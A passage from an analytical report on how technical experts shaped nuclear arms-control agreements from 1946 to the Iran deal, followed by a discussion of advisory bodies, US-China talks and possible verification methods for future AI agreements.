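| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67% | 15 years |
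| Enriched uranium | No more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Fordow | No enrichment of uranium and no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Reprocessing and uranium metal | None, with narrow exceptions | 15 years |
| Arak reactor | A new core, with all spent fuel sent abroad | Life of the reactor |
| Centrifuge rotors | IAEA monitoring of production and stocks | 20 years |
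| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |
| Computer models of bombs and certain work with explosives | None, with some exceptions for approved civil uses | No end date |

The permitted 300 kg of gas contains about 200 kg of uranium, of which 7.4 kg is uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity.

The reactor at Arak could have given Iran a second route to a bomb. Iran proposed a redesign, and Argonne National Laboratory refined it. According to the Arms Control Association (2021), the original design would have produced about 6.5 kg of plutonium a year, and the new one about 1 kg. At the lower rate, Iran would need eight years to accumulate a significant quantity, and it had promised to send the spent fuel abroad. The reduced output and the removal of spent fuel gave more protection than the lower quality of the plutonium, since reactor-grade plutonium can also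 be used in a bomb.

### How to estimate breakout time

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimated that enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb would take about 4,000 SWU. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges had averaged 0.79 SWU a year each.

Breakout time = 4,000 / (5,060 × 0.79) ≈ 1 year

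This estimate must account for the uranium that Iran has already enriched. By the Wisconsin Project's figures, 1,053 kg of gas enriched to 3.5% would be enough for one bomb, and enriching it to weapons grade would take only 955 more SWU. The deal allows Iran 300 kg, about 28% of that amount. Iran could therefore make 28% of the bomb's uranium from this stock with about 270 SWU. Making the rest from natural uranium would take about 2,860 SWU. The total of 3,130 SWU would take a little over nine months.

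The result also depends on how much uranium a bomb needs and how well the centrifuges perform. The Wisconsin Project assumed a core of 16 kg, plus losses in manufacture. Heinonen used the IAEA's significant quantity, about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which takes about 5,000 SWU to produce. He also assumed that the latest IR-1s each provide 1 SWU a year. The table applies both sets of assumptions to 5,060 centrifuges.

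| Work for one bomb | Output per centrifuge per year | Time from natural uranium | Time if Iran also uses the 300 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 SWU | 0.79 SWU | 12 months | 9 months |
| 4,000 SWU | 1 SWU | 9½ months | 7½ months |
| 5,000 SWU | 0.79 SWU | 15 months | 12½ months |
| 5,000 SWU | 1 SWU | 12 months | 10 months |

In this simple calculation, Iran would need a full year only if it used the IAEA's full quantity and its centrifuges worked no better than their past average. The governments' secret models may have included delays that the calculation leaves out, such as the time needed to reconnect the centrifuges.

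### Why some analysts got three months

The political scientist Alan Kuperman accepted that the official assumptions gave about a year but thought them too optimistic. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, published eight days before the final deal, he changed three of them:

- A bomb might need only 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27 kg, which would cut the time from twelve months to six.
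- Iran might turn a sixth of its near-20% uranium back into gas and enrich it further, which would cut the time to four months.
- Iran might reinstall 1,000 stored centrifuges of a better type, the IR-2m, which would cut it to three months.

A former American negotiator replied in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* that a country risking war for its first bomb would not gamble on using less material. This is plausible but a guess about Iranian behaviour, and Kuperman's 13 kg came from a published estimate for a bomb-maker with little skill. The final text largely dealt with Kuperman's second point by requiring Iran to turn its near-20% uranium into reactor fuel, dilute it or send it abroad, and by banning plants for turning the fuel back into gas.

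The dispute over stored centrifuges was harder to settle because nobody could test the claims unless Iran tried to break out. Brookings pointed out that Iran had needed two years to install about 11,000 machines and that inspectors would notice any rush to reinstall them. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who heads a research institute in Washington, still put the breakout time at six to seven months, mainly because of the IR-2m machines (The Tower). Salehi later warned that Iran could reinstall everything within 45 days, which a Belfer Center brief described as plausible.

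All these estimates concerned plants that inspectors were already watching. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* notes that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. It adds that Iran would need several more months to turn the uranium into a weapon and would be unlikely to risk war for a single bomb. Breakout time was therefore useful for comparing proposals but did not reliably predict what Iran would do.

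### The contest in Congress

On 8 August 2015, 29 American scientists and engineers wrote to Obama in support of the deal. They included Richard Garwin and Sidney Drell, who had advised on the test ban, and Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. The letter, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *US Scientists Endorse Deal in Obama Letter*, called the limits more stringent than those of any previously negotiated non-proliferation framework. The claim is defensible because the Security Council had imposed the stricter inspections in Iraq after 1991 rather than negotiating them. At the time, the White House was trying to keep the support of at least a third of one chamber of Congress, enough to sustain a veto. Moniz quoted the letter at length in a speech that month.

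Other specialists objected to the inspection rules. If Iran and the IAEA disagreed about access to an undeclared site, the deal gave them 14 days to settle it, a joint commission another seven to advise, and Iran three more to comply. Moniz argued that 24 days was too short to remove all traces of uranium. In 2003 Iran delayed access to a site in Tehran for six months, and inspectors' samples still revealed nuclear work. Heinonen agreed that this was true of large plants but worried about smaller work, such as shaping uranium parts for a bomb. He said the delay reduced the chance of detection "exactly where the system is weakest" (Hot Air, *24-day period for nuke inspections in Iran deal is challenged by some experts*, 2015).

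Both men had a point. Moniz's example was about uranium, which leaves traces, but computer models and detonator tests may not. The deal permanently banned this modeling and testing without giving inspectors a reliable way to detect it.

Critics also wanted a full account of Iran's past research on nuclear weapons. Without it, inspectors would not know which people and workshops to watch. The deal required Iran to answer the IAEA's questions but not to admit that it had pursued weapons. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003 and had continued some work until 2009. The IAEA's board then closed the matter, although Iran had not answered all of the agency's questions.

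The strongest objection to the deal was that its limits would expire. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that the breakout time would fall to about ten weeks in year 13 and to less than three weeks in year 16, even if Iran obeyed every rule. Supporters did not dispute that the limits would end, but answered that the Additional Protocol would remain and that without a deal Iran could expand its nuclear program at once.

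The votes followed party lines more than technical arguments. On 10 September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution rejecting the deal, two short of the 60 needed. The next day the House voted 269 to 162 against approving the deal. No Republican in either chamber voted for it. The deal survived because Congress had to pass a law to stop it, whereas a treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate. But because the Senate had never approved it as a treaty, it was easier for the next president to leave.

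### Compliance and withdrawal

The deal took effect on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps. Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and 98% of its enriched uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and had filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. Over the next three years, the IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was within the main limits. Iran twice exceeded the limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, both times by less than a tonne, and corrected the excess.

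President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected to the deal's expiry dates, its inspection rules and its lack of limits on Iran's missiles and regional allies. His own administration had twice certified in 2017 that Iran was complying.

Iran waited a year for the European countries to make up for its economic losses, but they could not. From July 2019, it exceeded one limit after another. It reached an enrichment level of 20% in January 2021, then stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and reached 60% that April. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard (2020) estimated the breakout time at 3.8 months in February 2020. By mid-2022, Iran had 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains slightly more than a significant quantity. The Institute for Science and International Security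 then published *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*. Under the deal, the breakout time would not have fallen below three weeks until 2031.

Talks on reviving the deal failed in 2022. By then the old limits would no longer have provided a year's warning, because Iran had learned to build and run much better centrifuges. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (Misztal and Ruhe, 2022) estimated a warning time of 4.8 to 6.5 months. Misztal and Ruhe worked for an advocacy group that opposed the talks, but the Biden administration reportedly also expected much less than a year.

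### War and the return of UN sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. The strikes left the status of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan unclear and destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

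UN sanctions returned in September 2025. The UN Security Council had endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which included a way around the veto that Bernard Baruch had failed to abolish in 1946. If a party complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August, shortly before it expired. The procedure worked as intended, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and Iran still did not readmit inspectors to the bombed sites.

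Nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In November the IAEA asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The agency does not know whether the Isfahan plant contains nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

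### Technical and political failures

The deal failed mainly for political reasons. The American and Iranian governments both had reliable measurements of Iran's nuclear activities but acted on other grounds. The United States left while inspectors were reporting that Iran was within the main limits, and a better estimate of breakout time would not have resolved Trump's complaints about missiles and regional allies. Iran's decision to enrich to 60% was also political, since it had no ordinary civil need for such uranium.

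The expiry dates were a political compromise. Scientists on both sides could calculate the technical consequences of the limits ending, and largely agreed on them. They could not say whether 10 or 15 years of restraint was worth the concessions made in return, because that depended on what Iran would want once the limits ended and on what it would do without a deal.

The inspection rules had technical weaknesses, and later events partly supported both sides of the 2015 argument. In 2019 the IAEA found uranium particles at an undeclared site near Tehran that Iran had cleared, which supported Moniz's confidence in sampling. The particles also suggested that the account of Iran's past work was incomplete, as critics had said. In 2020 Iran kept inspectors out of two other sites for about seven months. The United States had left the deal by then, and the remaining parties did not use the 24-day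 procedure, which therefore remained untested.

Some of the technical damage will be hard to undo. After Iran restricted monitoring in 2021, the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuge parts Iran was making. The agency's last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% dates from 13 June 2025, and it cannot establish the stock's present size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Analysts in 2015 disagreed about how to calculate Iran's breakout time, but they had figures that inspectors had checked, whereas in late 2026 nobody outside Iran has reliable figures for its enriched uranium or working centrifuges.

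## When experts changed the outcome

Experts in the eight cases from 1946 to 2015 usually had more influence over how an agreement would work than over whether governments wanted one. In the table comparing the cases, a political decision "came first" if governments had already committed to a goal and wanted help reaching it.

| Case | Main question for experts | Who chose them | Did a political decision come first? | Did the sides share data? | How accurate was the advice? | What governments did |
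|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control, 1946 | How could the world control atomic energy? | The US government | No | No, most of the facts were American secrets | Wrong about denatured plutonium and scarce uranium | The US changed the plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it |
| Complete test ban, 1958–63 | Can instruments tell small explosions from earthquakes? | Each government | No | Some, from very few explosions | American estimates were much too pessimistic | Failed to agree |
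| Partial test ban, 1963 | How dangerous is fallout? | Government agencies, while critics volunteered | No | Little, and each side could monitor alone | Good on exposure, still uncertain on low doses | Banned all but underground tests |
| NPT safeguards, 1968–97 | How can inspectors check plants without exposing industrial secrets? | Governments and the IAEA | Yes | Yes, for declared material | Good for small stores, poor for large plants and secret ones | Adopted the rules and widened them after 1991 |
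| Joint measurements, 1986–90 | How large are Soviet tests? | A private group and the Soviet Academy, then both governments | Yes, the 1974 limit | Yes, from 1986 | Critics of the official estimates were closer to the truth | Ratified the 1974 treaty |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1983–91 | How can neighbours inspect each other? | Both governments, while physics societies volunteered | Yes, from 1985 | Yes | No known failure | Created ABACC |
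| Comprehensive ban, 1976–96 | Can a network detect secret tests, and can weapons last without testing? | Governments | No for the network, yes for the weapons | Yes | Good so far | Adopted the treaty, which is still not in force |
| Iran, 2015 | Which limits give a year's warning? | Governments | Yes | Inspection data yes, models no | Iran never put the estimate to the test | Adopted the limits, but the US left in 2018 |

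### Patterns and exceptions

Experts' work was most likely to reach the final agreement when governments had already decided what they wanted. The inspection rules under the NPT, ABACC and the limits on Iran's centrifuges all followed a political commitment. The Conference of Experts met in 1958 without such a commitment. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the exception, because seismologists designed most of its monitoring network when no treaty was in prospect.

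Scientists who worked from the same data usually reached similar conclusions, as they did when the six governments modeled Iran's breakout time. The exception was the 1959 meeting in Geneva, where scientists drew different conclusions from shared readings of only a few explosions. The amount of data may therefore matter more than whether the sides share it.

The accuracy of experts' advice affected its influence less than one might expect. General Groves's poor forecast of when the Soviets would build a bomb influenced Truman more than a much better forecast did, and American demands for inspections around 1960 were based on inflated earthquake counts. President Clinton's choice of a zero-yield test ban in 1995 is an exception because the advice he followed has held up well, though it also supported a treaty he already wanted.

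Experts inside government generally achieved more than outsiders. Ernest Moniz and Ali Akbar Salehi could agree on a number and get their leaders to accept it, while the physics societies of Argentina and Brazil campaigned for years without a formal role. The Natural Resources Defense Council's project in Kazakhstan is the exception, although it depended on Gorbachev's approval.

Sound technical work did not ensure that an agreement would last, as the American withdrawal from the Iran deal shows. ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by Brazil and Argentina, has lasted since 1991, but the two countries had little fear of each other to begin with.

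### Did American experts persuade Moscow?

The political scientist Emanuel Adler makes the bolder claim that experts can give governments a goal they did not have before. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that an American epistemic community developed the idea of nuclear arms control, that the American government adopted it, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. His main evidence is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against missiles. The treaty did not directly address proliferation, but it is the best-known test of the theory.

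In the late 1950s, economists, physicists and strategists argued that two enemies could both gain by making a surprise attack pointless, even if neither trusted the other or gave up its weapons. This required each side to have missiles that could survive an attack and strike back. Missile defence threatened this arrangement. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and expects 100 to survive a surprise attack. If its enemy has a defence that can stop 100 missiles, that defence is of little use against all 1,000, but it could stop the entire retaliation. It would therefore help the attacker most, and the other side would build more missiles to overcome it.

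According to a historian Adler cites, most senior American officers found this reasoning odd because it seemed to imply that the United States should not defend its own cities. The theory nevertheless spread quickly among civilians. A book based on a 1960 issue of the journal *Daedalus* sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, and President Kennedy brought several members of the community into government. Some had already worked on the test ban. Eisenhower's first science advisory committee had included Hans Bethe, James Fisk, Robert Bacher and Lloyd Berkner.

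American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues in private meetings that missile defences would feed the arms race. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper making this argument at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. The chemist Paul Doty led the American side of a smaller Soviet-American group that met for ten years from 1965.

Soviet leaders took years to change course. In November 1964 they paraded a new interceptor missile, Galosh, and then built a defence around Moscow. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument when President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to him in person. A year later the Soviet Union agreed to talks on offensive missiles and missile defences. When the United States proposed in April 1970 to allow each side only one or two defensive bases, the Soviet delegation accepted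 the principle immediately.

The order of events fits Adler's theory, since the policy changed a few years after the arguments were made. But Adler's own notes list other reasons for the Soviet Union to sign. It was behind in the technological race, wanted recognition as an equal, hoped for better relations with the West and could save money. A government that expected to lose a race in missile defence had good reason to ban such defences, whether or not it accepted the scientists' argument that they were dangerous. The Soviet Union also kept its defence around Moscow, as the treaty allowed, while the United States closed its only base in 1976. Soviet leaders would have been less likely to keep theirs if American scientists had convinced them that defences were dangerous.

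### Congress, Vietnam and cost

Historians who study the American side give more weight to domestic politics. According to the publisher's summary of James Cameron's *The Double Game*, Kennedy and Johnson had doubts about the nuclear build-up but continued missile defence because they feared the political cost of cancelling it. In January 1967 Johnson asked the past and present White House science advisers whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work, and they told him it would not. According to the National Security Archive, his administration still decided that summer to build a small system, under pressure from hawks in Congress and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

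Two years later similar advice had much more effect because the public mood had changed. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes how anger over the Vietnam War grew into a wider revolt against military spending. President Nixon's missile defence programme, Safeguard, became an early target, and critics attacked its cost and feasibility. In August 1969 the vice president had to break a tied Senate vote to save its funding. By late 1970 Nixon also had little to show for his efforts in Vietnam and China. Cameron argues that Nixon sped up the arms talks because he needed a success.

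The treaty's terms closely reflect this fight. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, reports that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted the full Safeguard system of 12 sites and thought the United States could build a far better defence than the Soviet Union. By the autumn of 1969 they concluded that Congress would pay for only two sites. They then supported a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level. When Congress seemed willing to fund more sites, they tried to reopen the terms, at one point asking for four American sites to one Soviet site. The final treaty allowed each side two.

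Laird and Packard backed the treaty without accepting the arms controllers' theory. They saw it as a way to delay the Soviet Union until politics at home improved. They also wanted to continue research, while officials at the State Department and the arms control agency argued for banning missile defences altogether.

Scientists still mattered in the Senate. The strategist Herman Kahn, who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90% of the scientists who spoke publicly or advised part-time on defence opposed such a system. According to an account that Adler quotes, their testimony separated the questions science could answer from those that needed political judgment. Senators who were tired of military spending could therefore cite respected physicists when they voted against the programme.

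Adler's theory therefore explains the idea of limiting defences much better than it explains the treaty's timing or terms. It is hard to see why McNamara would have asked a rival to limit its defences if scientists had not argued for it. But they had been doing so since at least 1964, and the argument succeeded only when Congress would not pay for a large system and the Soviet Union feared a better American one.

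### Experts who disagreed with one another

Adler accepts that his community had internal factions and rivals outside it. The political scientist Robert Gilpin had made such divisions his main subject in a 1962 book, which the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* summarises. Gilpin divided American nuclear scientists into three schools:

- The control school wanted international control of atomic energy.
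- The finite containment school accepted that the United States needed nuclear weapons to contain the Soviet Union, but was reluctant to build ever more powerful ones.
- The infinite containment school, which included Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, thought the arms race would continue until the two countries settled their political differences.

The schools overlapped, and some scientists, including Oppenheimer, moved between them. The first serious split came in 1949 and 1950, when the government's scientific advisers opposed developing the hydrogen bomb and Teller campaigned for it.

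Gilpin's account explains why scientists with the same technical knowledge gave opposite advice. The four men who had directed the Livermore laboratory, for example, disagreed about the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The account works less well for the Geneva talks of 1959, where the scientists divided by nationality. It also cannot predict which school will win. Teller's side won the argument over the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and lost in the Senate in 1963, and in both cases politicians chose between scientists of high standing.

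Gilpin recommended making scientists with opposing views work together, preferably in studies that lasted months and included people from outside government. The JASON study of 1995, which brought together weapon designers and academics, came close to this. The American delegation of 1958 also balanced supporters and opponents of a test ban, but that did not make up for the lack of an agreed policy in Washington.

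The historian Benjamin Wilson goes further and doubts that the arms controllers were independent at all. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says they represented powerful weapons institutions, including contractors, and used the theory of stability to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He says they always argued for more weapons research and dismissed disarmament as impossible to verify.

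The ABM Treaty restricted deployment but left much research unrestricted, which seems to support Wilson. But Maurer's evidence shows that the Pentagon insisted on this, while arms controllers wanted a stricter ban. Wilson's argument more strongly undermines the belief that scientists deserved trust because they were independent of the military. Most of the influential experts in the eight cases worked for institutions that an agreement would affect, such as weapons laboratories and nuclear energy agencies.

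### Protest and great-power bargains

Protest movements may also explain why governments began to negotiate. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, summarises his research on protests against nuclear tests, missile defence and the 1980s arms race. He found that protesters could put a subject on the agenda and help win ratification, but had little influence over the terms once serious talks began.

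Eisenhower was open to arms control but had little interest in halting nuclear tests. Protest at home and abroad convinced his administration that it had to give the subject priority. In the 1980s the nuclear freeze movement demanded that both superpowers stop adding to their arsenals. The movement never got that agreement, but the Reagan administration opened talks sooner than it had planned.

This fits the history of fallout well. Protesters and researchers worked together, so it makes little sense to credit only one group. Protesters could point to a specific danger because researchers had measured strontium-90, and the protests gave officials a reason to care about those measurements. Protest explains much less about ABACC or the Iran deal, which governments negotiated without a mass movement behind them.

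Bargains between the great powers explain some outcomes that the influence of experts does not. Cameron, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, links the Partial Test Ban Treaty to fears of a West German bomb. The treaty made it harder for West Germany to develop one, and in exchange Soviet leaders were expected to leave West Berlin alone. The NPT also depended on a deal about Germany. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes an understanding between 1964 and 1966 that preserved NATO's nuclear arrangements but denied West Germany weapons of its own. American officials let a plan for a jointly crewed missile fleet lapse, and Soviet officials stopped demanding an explicit ban on sharing nuclear weapons within NATO. Diplomats and political leaders settled these matters, and technical experts had little to contribute.

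### Access that proves too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both would save money, because inspectors who can prove compliance may also learn where a state is vulnerable. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections. A deal must reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting side a decisive military advantage.

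They express the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving aside the fact that states value future benefits less than present ones, a state will keep a deal if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches a round that fails. S is the largest reward the other party can offer for compliance, G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss if the other party finds out, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

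Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The profit from cheating is then 3, and the deal holds only if τ is at least 22%. If satellites alone provide a τ of 10%, the parties need inspectors. But inspectors may also reveal how to attack the state's bases. If what they learn makes an attack more attractive to the other side than the deal, no level of inspection will work.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They argue that after 1991 Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had no weapons to hide, because it feared that the United States would use the access to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to watch Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies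 could count without inspectors.

The argument also fits several of the eight cases. Soviet leaders resisted foreign inspectors in 1946 and around 1960, and the partial test ban of 1963 did not require any. The ABM Treaty also relied on satellites instead of inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman are less convincing when they argue that domestic hawks block agreements only because rivals refuse inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. Better monitoring would not have won over many of the senators who rejected the test ban in 1999, and President Trump left the Iran deal despite its inspections.

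Their model also treats how much a given level of monitoring reveals as fixed, but experts can change this. The Karlsruhe system and the compromise over the screens at Resende both limited what inspectors would see. Such designs probably made agreement possible where governments were willing but worried about secrets. They could not help where leaders wanted the weapons more than the deal, as Stalin did in 1946.

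### How much the cases can prove

Eight cases are too few to support firm rules. They are also not independent, because Bethe, Sidney Drell and Richard Garwin each appear in more than one, and negotiators learned from earlier attempts. Experts were prominent in all eight, so the cases cannot show how often governments reach agreements without experts.

Researchers also study successes more than failures. Adler studied a treaty that governments signed, and the best-known work on Argentina and Brazil explains why they agreed. One exception is the thesis *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, which examines whether an epistemic community was behind American and Russian nuclear programmes of the 1990s, many of which later faltered. If experts were just as active and united in programmes that failed, their unity cannot explain the successes.

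Maurer notes that records of Soviet decisions are scarcer than records of American ones. New documents can overturn familiar accounts. For example, Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses official Soviet papers to argue that President Reagan's missile defence programme was not decisive in forcing the Soviet Union to make concessions, although many people credit it with doing so.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from participants, including the Norwegian seismologists, the signatories of the 1983 physicists' declaration and Salehi. Knopf had joined the nuclear freeze protests he later studied. Adler relied partly on American scientists' memoirs and thanked Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, for comments. Their accounts may still be accurate, but people tend to overestimate the importance of meetings they attended. Records of what Soviet leaders said to one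 another about missile defence between 1967 and 1970 would test Adler's theory better than another American scientist's memoir.

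## Who advises governments on AI agreements in 2026

No international agreement limits how powerful an AI system a country or company may build. Governments receive much expert advice about such systems, but little of it reaches negotiators. Three international groups of scientists publish assessments or appeals, but negotiators do not have to consider them. The United States and China have begun official talks on AI but have not announced which experts, if any, will take part.

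### Three advisory bodies

| Body | Mandate | Who chooses the members | Recent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a review of the evidence on AI risks | The chair, Yoshua Bengio, recruits the writers, and about thirty governments and several international organisations nominate advisers | Second edition, February 2026 |
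| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The General Assembly asked in August 2025 for yearly summaries of research on AI's risks and benefits | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them | First yearly report, due in July 2026 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | None from any government | The private organisers invite scientists | Shanghai statement, July 2025 |

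The *International AI Safety Report* is the most detailed of the three. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led more than 100 experts in writing the second edition. They make no policy recommendations but describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt useless rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The American government backed the first edition but not the second, Bengio confirmed to *Time*.

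The UN panel has a stronger legal basis but no more power. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they go to a yearly conference where governments exchange views but don't negotiate a treaty. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's members, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel is not allowed to study military uses of AI, which are the subject of the most specific promise American officials have reported from the talks with China.

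The International Dialogues resemble the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War. Since 2023 they have brought together Chinese and Western scientists, who have agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should never cross, such as copying themselves without permission. In Shanghai the scientists asked governments to make such limits verifiable. Two of the Chinese signatories, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, have no authority to negotiate, but Asia Society's analysis *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the autumn talks, describes them as influential in China.

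Like the three AI bodies, the seismologists who met in Geneva from 1976 had no treaty to work on, but governments had told them to design a specific system. None of the AI bodies has such an assignment.

### The American and Chinese talks

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and diplomats led the Chinese one. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society says they lapsed mainly because they were led by generalists rather than by institutions that understood the technology and had authority over it.

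Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Trade officials then took up the subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the delegations that met in New York on 20 September (Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026)). China's commerce ministry counts that meeting as the first AI dialogue and treats it as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

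Within a week, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text refers simply to AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the difference means little. Neither text defines an incident, and that omission matters more.

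A near miss may have made the channel more urgent. Huxiu's *Zhong-Mei AI juti tanle shenme?* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN story of 18 September about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst rejected the report. The commentary links the incident to the talks because of the dates, but neither government has, and the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue four months before CNN published its story.

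On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Huxiu adds that they had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

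Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent gave the only details the next day, in an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first statement would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second might not. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

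In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the September agreement is not arms control, because it limits nothing and includes no verification. She groups it with the Cold War's confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. That description is fair, and it also fits what the governments have disclosed about Shenzhen.

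Neither government has publicly given technical experts a defined place in the dialogue or the channel. Exchanging test methods would require people who test models, but Bessent did not say who they would be. Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, knows more about testing advanced models than any other part of the American government, but it cannot order a company to do anything. Bessent has the president's confidence, but his staff is small and has many other duties. The Energy Department and its nuclear laboratories have examined Anthropic's models under top-secret conditions since April 2024 to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

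China has no direct counterpart to CAISI. The country's AI Safety and Development Association is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Some members test models, but the network itself does not. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. Neither China nor the United States has yet named anyone who combines expertise and authority as Ernest Moniz and Ali Akbar Salehi did in the Iran talks.

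### What inspectors could measure

Developers create an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement focus on these chips because they are expensive, they can be counted, and the largest models need so many of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 interviews with experts to work out how states could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

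They divide the task much as nuclear inspectors do. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared training runs happened as the developer described and that the resulting models passed the required tests. They would also have to show that nobody was using known data centres for undeclared work or hiding data centres or large collections of chips elsewhere. IAEA inspectors neglected undeclared work in Iraq before 1991.

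Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save the model's state at regular intervals, along with the data and code. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, rerun them on computers that both sides trusted, and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 45 of them would give about a 90% chance of catching at least one false one. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors would have to tolerate small discrepancies, and a developer could try to hide cheating within them. Researchers demonstrated an early version of this method on image-recognition models in 2021, and others soon found ways to forge the records.

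Repeating a run cannot reveal a second, secret one in the same building. For that, inspectors would estimate how much work the chips could have done and compare it with what the developer declared:

Operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed achieved

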